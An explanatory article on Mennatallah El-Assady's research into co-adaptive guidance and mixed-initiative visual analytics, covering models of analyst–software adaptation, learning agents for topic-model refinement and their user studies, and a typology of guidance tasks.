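# Mennatallah El-Assady's research on co-adaptive guidance and mixed-initiative analysis

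## How analyst and software are meant to adapt to each other

Mennatallah El-Assady is an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich and heads its Interactive Visualization and Intelligence Augmentation Lab, according to a 2026 iMEdD interview, *Opening the “black box” with explainable AI*. Her research on how analysts and data-analysis software adapt to each other began at the University of Konstanz in Germany, and nearly all of it is joint work. Fabian Sperrle is first author on most of the papers. Other recurring co-authors are Daniel Keim and Astrik Jeitler in Konstanz, Jürgen Bernard in Zurich, and Davide Ceneda, Silvia Miksch and Ignacio Pérez-Messina in Vienna.

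El-Assady's research is in visual analytics, which combines automated computation with interactive charts so that a person can steer the computation and interpret the results. For example, a program might group a bank's customers by their spending and draw each group as a coloured cloud of dots. An analyst who decides that two of the clouds belong together can then merge them. Early tools mostly drew the pictures and left the next step to the analyst. Newer ones also make suggestions or carry out part of the work. According to *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), they do this with simple rules of thumb, machine learning and, most recently, large language models. Researchers call a system mixed-initiative when either the person or the software can take the next step.

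The field calls this kind of active help "guidance". Ceneda, Gschwandtner and colleagues (2017), in *Amending the Characterization of Guidance in Visual Analytics*, define it as "a computer-assisted process that aims to actively resolve a knowledge gap" that a user encounters during an interactive session. The gap is whatever the analyst needs to know to continue. The analyst may not know what to look for, such as which customers deserve a closer look, or how to find it, such as which of the forty settings would separate them.

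Ceneda and colleagues wrote their note partly because the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had asked them, at the conference where they presented the idea, to clarify the roles of guidance and the user. They answered that guidance consists of suggestions, and the user decides whether to follow them. They compare guidance to a mentor who does not know the solution to a student's problem but can hint at ways to approach it. If a program could compute the exact answer, they add, nobody would need visual analytics.

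Guidance comes in three degrees, depending on how much control the software takes. A phone's map app is orienting when it colours congested streets red, directing when it lists three routes with the fastest on top, and prescribing when it announces the next left turn and shows no alternative. In *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) write that orienting points to options that may be relevant, while directing also ranks them. They expect orienting to be enough for experts, while novices may need a prescription. In an analysis tool, orienting would mean highlighting a few data points, directing would mean ranking alternative charts, and prescribing would mean changing a setting automatically. Such an automatic change is somewhat at odds with the promise that the user may ignore any suggestion.

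### What the definition left out

Over a year, a mentor changes the hints they give a student, and the student gets some idea of which hints to trust. Ceneda and colleagues' model allows the software to draw on the history of past interactions, but it doesn't describe how the analyst or the software changes.

In *Learning and Teaching in Co-Adaptive Guidance for Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, Sperrle, Jeitler and colleagues (2020) wrote that guidance often lacks adaptivity. They proposed co-adaptive guidance, in which analyst and software each change their picture of the data, the task and each other as the work proceeds. The same five researchers, including El-Assady, extended this short position paper into a full model in *Co-Adaptive Visual Data Analysis and Guidance Processes* (Sperrle, Jeitler and colleagues, 2021). The model describes adaptation at three scales: long phases, a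 cycle of action and reaction that repeats within them, and the direction in which knowledge flows in a single exchange.

In 2018, Collins and colleagues called Ceneda's model too abstract for practical use. They divided what an "intelligent guide" knows into prior knowledge, knowledge from the session and knowledge of the current situation. Sperrle and colleagues object that this account does not explain how the knowledge gets updated or who controls the change. They also say that many visual analytics systems were called mixed-initiative simply because they included a component that recommended other charts or models, with little thought given to when a recommendation would be welcome.

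### Three phases for the software

At the largest scale, the software passes through three phases, initialize, refine and automate, which derive from Benjamin Bloom's 1956 taxonomy of learning. In its later wording, the taxonomy ranks what a learner can do with new material in six steps: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. It is useful here because a teacher can test each step. Just as a teacher needs an exam to find out whether a class has learned something, an analyst needs a way to test adaptive software, because the screen may not show whether it has learned anything, or what.

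The Initialize phase covers the first two steps of Bloom's taxonomy. The software records which data the analyst works with, makes a first guess at the task and builds rough models of both. Otherwise it should stay in the background, since early interruptions irritate people. Developers can shorten this phase by training the models beforehand.

In the refine phase, the software fits those general models to one analyst. It learns which tasks the analyst performs in which situations, which parts of the data get the most attention, and where the work tends to stall. It also makes its first suggestions and learns from the analyst's reactions. Once the models are accurate enough, the software can begin to automate, carrying out steps the analyst would probably have taken anyway, evaluating results by criteria it has learned, or proposing a different strategy.

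The order is only a tendency. Software can reach the goals out of sequence, a change of task can make earlier learning obsolete, and the analyst and software can be at different stages. The model also doesn't specify what counts as "accurate enough", so each design team has to decide that for its own application.

The authors say the three phases reflect experience from building systems and are meant to start a discussion. They illustrate each phase with existing software, but most of its developers had not described it in these terms, so the match rests on the authors' interpretation and is not always close. Their example for the initialize phase is a prediction tool by Micallef and colleagues, which repeatedly asks users how relevant particular variables are until its predictions reach a certain quality. The questions improved the predictions in a user study, but the tool takes the initiative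 from the start, which the authors advise against in this phase. VIANA, a tool by Sperrle, El-Assady and others for marking up arguments in text, skips initialization because a set of subject-specific rules supplies the first suggestions.

### The cycle of action and reaction

A smaller cycle repeats within the phases. The analyst and the software each work from a model, in the loose sense of a stored picture, of the data and another of the task. The software also has a model of the user, which may cover expertise, preferences, biases and working memory. The analyst has a mental model of the software, including what its algorithms are good and bad at and what kinds of help it offers. The software usually has the better model of the data, since it can compute over all of it.

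Suppose an analyst in a city's road-safety office is using ten years of cycling accident records to draw up a list of junctions to rebuild. The software has ranked the junctions by number of accidents, and the analyst drags one of them from fortieth place to third. In the model, the drag is an action. The analyst's intent is to make severe injuries count for more than the number of accidents, and the expectation is that other junctions with severe injuries will now rise as well.

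The software registers the drag, compares it with the order its model predicted, infers new weights and redraws the list. The analyst then checks which junctions have moved up. If they are the ones with bad injuries, her understanding of the software was right, but if every junction near a school has moved up instead, she needs to correct it. The junction she dragged happens to be next to a school, and the software's new weights favour schools.

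Sperrle and colleagues, citing Wenskovitch and colleagues, note that one gesture can fit several intents and that several gestures can express the same intent. For example, moving data points around on a chart can mean many things, while moving a slider is fairly unambiguous.

The software typically interprets the analyst's actions by applying some form of machine learning to recorded inputs. The analyst usually cannot look inside the software's models and has to infer changes from what appears on the screen, so an adaptation with no visible effect breaks the cycle for her. The authors also want adaptations to be proportionate and predictable, so that labelling a handful of points changes the software's behaviour only a little. They concede that in practice many turns of the cycle are never completed, because most systems cannot identify what a user intends and busy users may not stop to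 analyse everything the software does.

### Who teaches whom

At the smallest scale, the model classifies each exchange by who starts it and who changes as a result. A party that intends to teach wants to change the other side, while a party that intends to learn wants to change itself. This gives four dynamics, each of which the 2021 paper names after the side that adapts. "System teaching" therefore means that the user teaches the system, although most readers will assume the opposite.

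| Name in the 2021 paper | Who starts | Who adapts | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| System teaching | Analyst | Software | The analyst teaches the software |
| User teaching | Software | Analyst | The software teaches the analyst |
| User learning | Analyst | Analyst | The analyst asks for help |
| System learning | Software | Software | The software asks for feedback |

Dragging the junction in the road-safety office was an example of system teaching. Podium, a ranking tool by Wall and colleagues, works much like this. Users reorder rows in a table, and the program infers which columns mattered to them. It then shows the resulting weights so that users can check whether they match what they had in mind.

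Next, the software highlights a cluster of night-time accidents in a suburb whose charts the analyst has never opened. This is user teaching, the most common of the four in existing guidance. Shao and colleagues built a version that tracks the user's eye movements and shows scatter plots unlike the ones the user has looked at, to counter a one-sided view of the data.

The analyst now wants to sort the suburb's accidents into groups but does not know how many to ask for, so she opens a help menu. This is user learning, because she starts the exchange and she is the one who changes. The clustering program Clustrophile 2 has such a menu, with scores that indicate how cleanly the data separate for different numbers of groups.

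Finally, the software can ask the analyst a question, such as whether the weather at the time of an accident matters for deciding which junctions to rebuild. The answer may not improve the current list of junctions, but it can improve later suggestions. El-Assady and her co-authors call this system learning and distinguish it from machine learning in general because the analyst's feedback supplies the missing knowledge. Their example is again the tool by Micallef and colleagues, which asks users about variables.

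These exchanges can overlap, and one can set off another. The authors recommend that a mixed-initiative system support several of the dynamics, and ideally all four, because choosing the wrong one at a given moment affects who feels in charge. For example, an analyst who wanted to ask the system a question may dislike being asked one instead.

### Expectations that nobody had tested

Even a well-timed exchange can go wrong, because analyst and software each rely on expectations about how the other will respond. Sperrle and colleagues list eight such expectations, based on Guidotti and colleagues' survey of methods for explaining machine-learning models.

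Causality is the expectation that a change on one side results from something the other side did. If the junction list reorders itself when the analyst has done nothing, she can't learn anything from the change. Consistency requires the software to act on a preference once it has learned it. Correctness is the assumption that both sides act correctly, although people misclick and training data can be biased. Monotonicity means that more of the same input moves the result in the same direction. If severe injuries raise a junction's rank, one more severe injury must never lower it.

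Agility is the speed of adaptation. The authors follow Pat Langley, who in 1999 preferred methods that learn quickly from a few examples over methods that end up more accurate but learn slowly, because each example takes up the user's time. Accuracy is how well the software infers which feature of the data the analyst meant by a vague gesture. Generality means that what the software has learned is abstract enough to carry over, which the authors say novices in particular expect.

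Transitivity is listed mainly as a caution to designers. A person who ranks junction A above B and B above C may still rank C above A, because each comparison can bring different features to mind. Following the psychologist Amos Tversky, the authors advise against letting software infer on its own that A ranks above C.

Some of these expectations conflict. Software that responds quickly to a change in behaviour will look inconsistent to an analyst who was only making an exception, and the authors do not say which expectation should take priority. The larger weakness is that the whole list is conjecture. The authors write that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated these expectations for co-adaptation, not even in the systems they use as examples. The closest evidence is earlier work which found that people more readily trust a classifier that respects the monotonic relations they expect,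 but a finished classifier differs from software that changes while someone is working with it. The authors suspect that violated expectations would reduce satisfaction and trust, and they ask psychologists to help find out.

In *A Wizard of Oz Study of Guidance Strategies and Dynamics*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2024) had 12 people play the software's part for 12 others and observed how they offered help. The helpers occasionally gave bad advice without knowing it was bad.

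### Automation and control

The 2021 paper states the purpose of this adaptation as "a high degree of machine automation that remains intelligible and controllable". A high degree of automation is hard to combine with intelligibility and control. To control the software, the analyst must understand what it does, and in this model she learns that by exchanging actions and reactions with it. Each step the software takes over removes one of these exchanges, so she teaches it less and watches it less, and her understanding of it becomes outdated just as it starts to act alone.

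The authors recognize this problem and want designers to build in points where users can review what the software has done and intervene. They also propose a visible history of changes, and sandboxes in which users can try out what the software has learned without altering it. These would probably help, but they take time, and saving the analyst's time was one reason to automate. The authors also raise the possibility that software might reject "bad" input, identified for instance by comparing it with other users' input. That seems sensible for a slip of the mouse, but where the task depends on the analyst's own preferences, it would override them in favor of the average user's.

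The automate phase also goes beyond guidance as Ceneda and colleagues described it, where the software makes a suggestion that the user may ignore. Here the software has already taken the step, and the user has to notice it to object.

In 2024, Holter and El-Assady separated the question of who decides from the question of who learns, whereas in the 2021 model software gains initiative as it learns. They surveyed work on human-AI collaboration since 2010, drafted a scheme of 17 properties in five groups, and revised it in interviews with nine doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The revised scheme has nine properties, grouped under agency (who decides), interaction and adaptation. Designers can fix the division of control in advance, as when a person drives in the city and the car drives itself on the motorway, or they can let the person and the software negotiate it during the work. Holter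 and El-Assady point out that negotiation is hard to build because someone still has to write its rules beforehand, and many analytical tasks have no agreed measure of who is better suited.

The interviews also changed who can give guidance and feedback in the scheme. In the first version, the AI gave guidance and the human gave feedback. Researchers with a background in machine learning, who did not regard humans as inherently superior, pressed for symmetry, and in the final version either side can give both. Under this scheme, for example, an analyst who states preferences to the topic-model agents that Sperrle, El-Assady and others built in 2021 is giving the AI prescribing guidance.

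Holter and El-Assady call a system co-adaptive if both the human and the software can learn, and they assume that a human always learns something from using a system. Any software that adapts at all therefore counts as co-adaptive, including all three systems they analyse. This is a much weaker test than the one intended in the 2021 paper, which included learning goals that could be checked. Some of the interviewees found the scheme's description of human learning too primitive, and Holter and El-Assady accept this as a limitation. The scheme also has no dimension for time, so it cannot separate a system that learns only at the start from one that keeps improving, although the co-adaptation model was meant to capture change over time.

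In her 2026 talk *Humans, Machines, and the Space Between*, El-Assady described adaptive guidance as a way to find the right moment to interact. In the slides, she called for "productive friction" and rejected full automation as a goal, because speed only brings failure sooner when the direction is wrong. In the interview with iMEdD, speaking mostly about writing and journalism, she said she gladly hands over routine work that is structured and unambiguous and where an error matters little. She said people should keep their agency where a task has several good solutions or depends on personal judgement, and where mistakes have serious consequences.

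This criterion differs from the one in the 2021 model, where the software may take over once its picture of the analyst is accurate enough. In the interview, whether it may take over depends on the task, however accurate that picture is. Taken literally, the newer criterion would leave little for the automate phase to do in the work for which the group developed co-adaptation. The group's main test case is refining topic models, algorithms that group documents by subject from the words they contain. Holter and El-Assady call that task subjective and dependent on context, which by the interview's standard is a reason for the analyst to keep making the decisions.

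## Software agents that learn when a suggestion is wanted

Suppose a political scientist wants to sort the transcript of a presidential debate by subject. A topic model can do this and label each group with its most characteristic words. Standard measures of the result include coherence, which is high when the words that describe a topic tend to occur together, and separation, which is high when different topics have different words. One way to refine the topics automatically is to try small repairs, such as merging two topics, and keep whichever raises the scores most.

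In 2018, El-Assady, Sperrle and colleagues found in *Visual Analytics for Topic Model Optimization based on User-Steerable Speculative Execution* that people did not like what this produced. Their system builds a tree of topics by adding one document at a time to the branch it most resembles. After each addition, it recalculates twelve quality measures. If they deteriorate, it pauses, applies six repairs to copies of the tree and lets the analyst preview each one. El-Assady and her colleagues call this speculative execution, after a technique in which a computer runs probable instructions in advance. Pérez-Messina's *A Typology of Guidance Tasks in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics Environments* calls the system Topic-Tree.

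For the test, an expert prepared models of three collections: 125 newsgroup posts, 100 news articles and the second 2012 debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. The expert made six models of each, three of them starting from a list of expected topics. Four people, two of them novices, then ranked the six from best to worst. These are the averages for the models that started from the list:

| Who chose the repairs | Average rank (1 best, 6 worst) | Average gain in quality measures |
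|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1.00 | 68% |
| Nobody (no repairs) | 2.75 | 67% |
| The software, always taking its top-rated repair | 3.83 | 92% |

The automatic models scored best, but people ranked them worst. The order stayed the same without the list of topics, though the ranks were closer together (4.17, 4.42 and 4.83). For the debate, however, people ranked the automatic model slightly ahead of the unrepaired one (2.75 against 3.0).

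If the software cannot determine from the scores which repair people want, it may be able to learn this from their reactions. In *Learning Contextualized User Preferences for Co-Adaptive Guidance in Mixed-Initiative Topic Model Refinement*, Sperrle, Schäfer and colleagues (2021) kept the tree and the six repairs and added a way to learn from those reactions.

### Six agents with one repair each

In the 2021 system, each repair has its own agent, a small program that suggests only that repair. One agent merges the most similar topics and another splits a topic in two. A third removes "topic chains", an artefact of the tree-building algorithm. The other three remove documents from the tree and reinsert them to try to place them better. One does this with very small topics, one with outliers and one with the worst topics.

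Since the repair does not change, an agent only has to learn when to offer it. Sperrle-Roth's (2026) dissertation, *Co-Adaptive Guidance in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, distinguishes this system, which adapts the contexts in which it gives guidance, from a companion tool for annotating arguments, which adapts the content of its suggestions.

The 2018 system stopped whenever it needed an answer from the analyst. In this one, new documents keep arriving while each suggestion waits on a card at the side of the screen, with a preview and a short explanation. The analyst can accept or reject the suggestion, and can also ask an agent for one when it has made none. An ignored suggestion expires after ten more documents and counts as rejected.

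An agent uses six pieces of information about the situation to learn when its repair is welcome. Five are quality measures: coherence, separation, the ratio of the two (distinctiveness), how unique the keywords are to their topics (certainty), and how much the similarities among subtopics vary (variance). The sixth records whether the latest document started a new topic, started a new subtopic or simply joined the tree.

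The software reduces each measure to the shape of its latest change, because exact values would make almost every situation unique and no analyst reacts to enough suggestions in one session to cover them all. The seven shapes are flat at a low, medium or high level, rising at a low or medium level, and falling at a medium or high level. A change of less than one percent counts as flat. A situation might be recorded as "coherence high and falling, separation medium and flat, new topic", with similar entries for the other measures.

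Even these descriptions seldom repeat in full, so the agents also store partial ones, such as "coherence high and falling". By the paper's formula, a description with six entries has 63 partial versions, so an agent can learn about many situations from a single click. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, an agent ignores a short description when a longer one that contains it has occurred exactly as often.

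### From reactions to a rule

For every description, full or partial, the agent keeps a tally of accepted and rejected suggestions and turns it into a weight:

weight = accepted / (accepted + rejected) − 0.5

The weight runs from −0.5, where people rejected everything, to 0.5, where they accepted everything. The agent drops weights between −0.25 and 0.25, because they reflect mixed reactions, and adds up the rest. If the sum is above zero, the agent makes its suggestion. The full method also adjusts each weight by the logarithm of how often the description has occurred, but the following example leaves out this adjustment.

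Suppose four descriptions fit the current state of the debate model, and the merging agent has ten earlier reactions for each. If nine, eight, two and six of those reactions were acceptances, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. The agent drops the 0.1 and adds the other three to get 0.4, so it suggests a merge.

The card also shows confidence and uncertainty scores. Confidence is the size of the sum divided by what it would be if all the remaining weights had the same sign, here 0.4 / 1.0, or 0.4. Uncertainty is the share of descriptions the agent dropped, here one in four, or 0.25. The card adds a warning when uncertainty is above 0.5.

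Now the political scientist rejects the merge. If that adds one rejection to each tally, the weights become about 0.32, 0.23, −0.32 and 0.05. The second weight now falls below the threshold and the first and third cancel out exactly, so the agent will not suggest a merge the next time these four descriptions apply. A single click can have this effect when the tallies are short.

Each reaction updates the tallies for both the moment when the agent made the suggestion and the moment when the analyst answered it. Clicking accept or reject counts twice as much as letting the suggestion expire. Sperrle and colleagues chose these values by experiment, drawing on *Progressive Learning of Topic Modeling Parameters* (El-Assady, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2017), in which users steered a topic model by judging individual documents.

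An agent with empty tallies would have no basis for judging whether a suggestion is wanted, so the authors filled the tallies in advance using 360 newsgroup posts in three batches. After each new post, every agent tried its repair. The agent recorded an acceptance if the repair brought the topics closer to the posts' original newsgroups, and a rejection if the repair made the match worse. The agents' first "preferences" therefore reflect agreement with newsgroup labels, and the authors say the technique currently needs pre-filled tallies to be effective.

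### Four experts and their agents

Four researchers, three from political science and one from computational linguistics, each spent 45 to 70 minutes refining a model of the second Obama–Romney debate during a recorded video call. At three points they rated the timing and helpfulness of the suggestions from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Average ratings were 3.75, 3.75 and 4.25 for timing, and 3.75, 4 and 3.75 for helpfulness.

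An average rise of half a point among four people is two points in total, and the authors say a larger and more controlled study would be needed to confirm a trend. No one used the system with the learning switched off, so the ratings cannot show that learning improved the timing. Two of the four said they found it hard to judge how much the system had learned from them, which is a gap in the co-adaptation the agents were built to support.

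The participants took teaching the agent seriously. One kept rejecting unwanted suggestions because this was "not helpful for me, but helpful for the model". Another let a suggestion that did not fit his plan expire, to avoid teaching the agent something wrong. But the system counts an expired suggestion as a rejection at half weight, so he still taught the agent to make fewer suggestions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) similarly warns designers of wearable assistants that a dismissal may not reflect a lasting preference and that an accepted suggestion may not have helped.

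All six agents can also make suggestions at the same time, which may matter for timing. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a proactive programming assistant that raised productivity, but people preferred it only when its interjections were limited and spaced out.

### Whose preferences the agents learned

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, the results "confirm that the rules learned by agents capture contextual user preferences". Two experiments are relevant to this claim. Both involved the same eight people, three of whom had taken part in the expert study.

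For the first experiment, a topic-modelling expert trained the agents on the second debate by accepting or rejecting their suggestions. The researchers then ran the trained agents on both debates and accepted every suggestion. Participants ranked the resulting lists of topic keywords.

On the first debate, which the agents had not seen in training, the automatic model had an average rank of 1.1 and the unrefined model 1.9, so seven of the eight participants preferred the automatic one. On the second debate, participants ranked three models, and the averages hardly differed: 1.9 for the automatic model, 2.0 for the unrefined one and 2.1 for the one the expert had supervised. Participants disagreed about whether they wanted few topics or many.

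Sperrle and colleagues call this an improvement on 2018, when the unrefined models clearly won across the three collections taken together. On the second debate, however, the automatic model was already slightly ahead in 2018, so the case for an improvement rests on the first debate. The result there is good for a method that had not been trained on that text, but it is hard to say what produced it. Nobody ranked a model refined by agents with only the newsgroup training, so the expert's teaching may have contributed a lot or very little. The supervised model, in which the expert had judged every suggestion, came last on the second debate, although all four annotators had ranked its 2018 counterpart first.

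The other experiment tested the rules more directly by showing participants half-built models and asking whether they would combine topics, split one, reinsert the worst one or do nothing. The agents' choice matched theirs in 35% of cases. Of the 70 answers, 23 were "reinsert", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched participants 33% of the time.

The match was 56% for the three computer scientists. If everyone gave about the same number of answers, it was roughly 22% for the other five, slightly worse than picking one of the four options at random. A computer scientist had trained the agents, and the authors suggest that different groups may need substantially different agents. The gap would be expected if the agents had picked up something of their trainer's taste, so it gives the abstract's claim some support. That support is weak because the group had only three people,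 who may simply share a profession's habits.

The paper also notes that splitting a topic and reinserting its documents have similar effects, and that treating the two as one answer would raise the overall match to 52%. But always guessing that combined answer would score 56%, because participants gave one or the other in 39 of 70 cases.

The agents are limited partly by what they can observe. Debate transcripts tend to produce a topic that consists of the moderator's phrases and has no subject of its own. Participants from computational linguistics aimed 47% of their answers at splitting or removing this topic, while the computer scientists consistently ignored it. An agent that tracks only whether measures rise or fall cannot recognize such a topic. The group already had a system that works with the meanings of words. In *Semantic Concept Spaces* (2019), El-Assady, Kehlbeck and colleagues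 let users regroup related words and passed the changes on to the topic model. Sperrle and colleagues list adding semantic information as future work.

The experiments used agents trained by one expert and asked other people what they thought. A better test of personal preference would have one person who wants a few broad topics and another who wants many narrow ones each train a set of agents. If the rules capture preferences, each person should prefer the model that their own agents make.

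### From one debate to another

If rules carried over to new texts, analysts would not have to start again each time. The researchers tested whether rules carried over between the first and second debates, which took place thirteen days apart with the same two candidates. The abstract's phrase "similar datasets" is accurate but may understate how alike the debates were.

They counted the situations each agent met in training and in each debate, and present the percentages as the share that reappeared. For the first debate, however, the percentages are just one count divided by the other. The merging agent met 118 situations in that debate and 120 in training, which gives 98%. The outlier agent's figure is 112%, which is impossible for a share. These figures show that the agents met similar numbers of situations, but not whether they were the same ones.

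A separate statistic identifies the situations most characteristic of each agent. Depending on the agent, 0% to 30% of those from training were still characteristic on the first debate, and 10% to 45% were on the debate used for training. So only some of what the agents learned carried over. The ranking, in which seven of eight people liked what the agents did to the unfamiliar debate, is stronger evidence for transfer.

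### Bubbles and easy acceptance

Participants compared the agents to their social media feeds. One worried that the system would rely too much on his first few reactions and never "recommend new options". Most participants saw a risk of a "bubble", in which the models also learn the analyst's biases.

This participant was reassured that the agents use only rules above a certain weight. But the threshold removes contested rules, and an early rule may not have been contested. Before the logarithmic adjustment, a rule with one acceptance and no rejections has a weight of 0.5, the highest possible. An agent's decision to stay silent can also be hard to reverse, because once it stops making suggestions in some situation, it gets few reactions that could change its tally unless the analyst thinks to ask for a suggestion.

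The authors treat the worry as a matter of balancing new options against what the software has already learned. After the study, they changed the agents so that a rejected suggestion is no longer repeated immediately. They also propose marking which agents follow the user's preferences and which are more exploratory. Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) report somewhat reassuring results from a different task in *Guided By AI*. Their participants explored a data set with the help of suggestions, and those who used the suggestions throughout looked at more data points and more varied ones.

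People's growing readiness to accept suggestions is harder to deal with. Sperrle and colleagues observed that some participants who began as sceptics soon accepted suggestions without checking them closely. The group had hoped for the opposite, and *Speculative Execution for Guided Visual Analytics* (2019) proposed that showing competing alternatives could reduce confirmation bias. In the 2018 expert study, one computer scientist said at the start that he would trust the system's recommendations over his own intuition, but he did grow more sceptical as he came to understand how it worked.

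Users' unchecked trust also distorts what software learns from their acceptances, because a careless click on "accept" counts as much as a considered one. The agent then makes the same suggestion more readily to someone who has stopped examining it, and may display more confidence in it.

Sperrle and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty and reducing confirmation bias are central challenges for guidance. Their cards faded the preview of an uncertain suggestion, but one of the four experts never noticed the fading. Ha and colleagues tried four levels of transparency and found no significant effect on how often people used suggestions or how much they trusted them. People also accepted more suggestions on the harder version of the task, even though those suggestions were less accurate.

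Other recent work suggests that people rarely check a system's output unless something prompts them to. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes clinicians who trusted a visual analysis tool's predictions unconditionally, including some that the research team knew to be wrong. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports that novices making charts with conversational AI tried to verify the data 3 times in 60 sessions. It recommends putting a second, independently calculated view next to the first, so that a mistake in one makes the two visibly differ. The agents' previews show what a repair would change, but they come from the same topic model as the repair, so they don't provide an independent check.

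Sperrle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their agents with any other guidance technique. They could have used the 2018 system, which interrupts whenever most of the visible measures fall or one of them drops quickly. El-Assady and colleagues had tested that fixed rule against moments that people had marked by hand as calling for a repair. It found 75% of them, and two thirds of its interruptions were justified. Without a similar test of the agents, it is unclear whether learning from the analyst picks better moments than a fixed rule does. *A Heuristic Approach for Dual Expert/End-User Evaluation of Guidance in Visual Analytics* (Ceneda, Collins, El-Assady and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight criteria for judging guidance, including "timely" and "adaptive".

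## How a suggestion can change the analyst's task

When one of the 2021 agents suggests merging two topics, it also changes the analyst's task. She may have been reading through the topics to see what the debate covered. Now she has a yes-or-no question to answer, and afterward she may not go back to reading.

In 2022, Pérez-Messina, Ceneda, El-Assady, Miksch and Sperrle set out to explain how a suggestion can change the analyst's task and to classify what guiding software does. They extended earlier theory and applied the resulting typology to three existing systems, but their paper contains no new experiment.

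### A guide that mirrors the analyst

El-Assady and her colleagues start from a 2014 model by Sacha and colleagues of how people gain knowledge from data. In an inner loop, the analyst does something to a chart and notices a result. In an outer loop, she interprets these results, forms a hypothesis and decides what to do next. The software in this model only carries out her instructions.

Pérez-Messina and colleagues add a "guide", the part of the software that makes suggestions, and give it two loops that mirror the analyst's. In the inner loop, called the guidance loop, the guide records what the analyst does, including mouse movements and long pauses (observation), and makes suggestions (provision). In the outer loop, called the inference loop, it compares what the analyst did with what it had predicted (expectation) and adjusts its later suggestions (adaptation). For example, it might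 start by treating all data points as equally interesting and then favour those the analyst keeps opening.

Software needs only the inner loop to count as guidance. Some systems hardly use even that loop, because they compute their suggestions from the data at the start and never change them in response to the user.

Suppose a historian is working through 20,000 letters from a shipping company. When she works without suggestions, she types in names, opens some letters, skips others and returns to earlier folders. These actions give the guidance system clues about what she is looking for. If the system suggests a letter and she clicks "open", the click shows only that she accepted the suggestion.

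The authors call this a short circuit. The historian acts on the suggestion without applying their own interpretation, and it returns to the software almost unchanged. They describe guidance as "double-edged" because it can make an analysis more fluid while depriving the software of information about the analyst's goals. This is a particular problem for co-adaptation, since the software needs that information to adapt. The topic-model agents had little to learn from except reactions to their own suggestions.

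### From one kind of search to another

A suggestion can also change which of four kinds of search the analyst is carrying out. These kinds come from Brehmer and Munzner's 2013 typology of visualization tasks, and they differ in whether the analyst knows what she is looking for (the target) and where to find it (the path).

| Search | Target known? | Path known? | In the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
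| Explore | No | No | The historian looks around to see what the archive contains |
| Locate | Yes | No | She wants the letter that reports a certain shipwreck but doesn't know which folder it is in |
| Browse | No | Yes | She reads through the Lisbon folder in case something stands out |
| Lookup | Yes | Yes | She opens a letter whose date and folder she already has |

Pérez-Messina and colleagues call a move from one kind of search to another a perspective change. Which change occurs depends on how much control the software takes:

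| Guidance | Search before | Search after |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | Explore, locate or browse | Lookup |
| Directing to a target | Explore or lookup | Locate |
| Directing to a path | Explore or lookup | Browse |
| Orienting | Any | Unchanged |

Suppose the historian is exploring. If the software lists five shipwrecks that the letters often mention, she has targets to locate. If it lists the three folders with the most unusual letters, she knows where to look and can browse. If it offers to open a particular letter, she has only a lookup left to do. The authors call directing and prescribing "disruptive" because they can replace the user's task in this way.

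Directing usually narrows a search, but it can also widen one. When the historian opens a letter she already knew about, the software might list other folders about the same voyage. The authors call this diverging guidance and suggest using it when a search has reached its end.

Orienting guidance adds information without changing the search, so each of its four forms is named for the search it supports. The software could "steer" a historian who is exploring by shading folders according to how many accidents they mention. It could "lead" her while she locates a letter by pointing out which features, such as sender or date, are worth checking. It could "indicate" by showing previews as she browses, and "pinpoint" by completing a date as she types it for a lookup.

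The step from prescribing to lookup is less convincing than the others. The kinds of search depend on what the analyst knows, but after a prescription, the software has chosen the target and the path. The historian knows which letter to open but not why it matters, so she may still have the gap in her knowledge that the guidance was supposed to close.

Designers can avoid this by showing more than the top choice. *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (Zajic, Hechtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for railway planners in Austria. The tool looks for equivalent locomotives at the same station that could swap the rest of their schedules, which can stop a delay from spreading. A planner first sees which stations offer promising swaps, and then a ranked list of all the swaps at one station, with details that the ranking leaves out. Zajic and colleagues chose this design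 so that planners could overrule the ranking. The team reports large time savings, although the planners who took part were also co-authors.

### Why, how, what and when

The typology uses four questions to describe each guidance task, its term for something a guide does. Three of the questions come from Brehmer and Munzner's typology of user tasks, so that designers can describe the user's tasks and the guide's in the same terms.

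"Why" is the guide's purpose, which is either to guide or to explain. Explaining includes reporting on its own state, answering questions about a suggestion, telling the user she has taken a wrong turn and asking for feedback. Guiding covers all four parts of the two loops, but the typology has detailed categories only for provision, which it divides by degree and then into finer forms such as "steer". It has no comparable categories for how a guide observes, expects or adapts, which are the parts co-adaptation depends on.

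"How" is the operation the guide performs. It can filter or rearrange data, as a user can, or introduce new data, for instance from the web. "What" covers the information the guide draws on, the answer it gives (a target or a path) and the means of conveying it, such as highlighting, text, animation or sound. "When" is the phase of the analysis, such as setting parameters, building a model or exploring. Guidance works only if the analyst and the guide are in the same phase.

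To analyse a system, a designer first lists the user's tasks and the guide's tasks separately, then sorts both by phase. Every guidance task must be linked to at least one user task in the same phase. The guide may observe that task, help with it, or do both, in which case the link is called co-adaptive. If the user's task is to produce something, such as a model, the guide may only observe, because the task involves no search that a suggestion could change. It can still use what it observes to help with another task. For example, it could observe how the historian groups letters and use her groups to suggest folders when she goes back to exploring.

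### Posters that rearrange themselves

*DesignScape* (O'Donovan, Agarwala and Hertzmann, 2015) presents one of the three systems, a design program for novices. The program has two versions with suggestions and one without, which is a simple editor in which elements snap into alignment.

The suggestive interface adds two panels. One shows three refinements of the current poster, from slight to more noticeable, and the other shows layouts in quite different styles for "brainstorming". The user hovers over a suggestion to preview it and clicks to accept it. The adaptive interface keeps the brainstorming panel but applies refinements automatically, so text and pictures move or change size while the user works.

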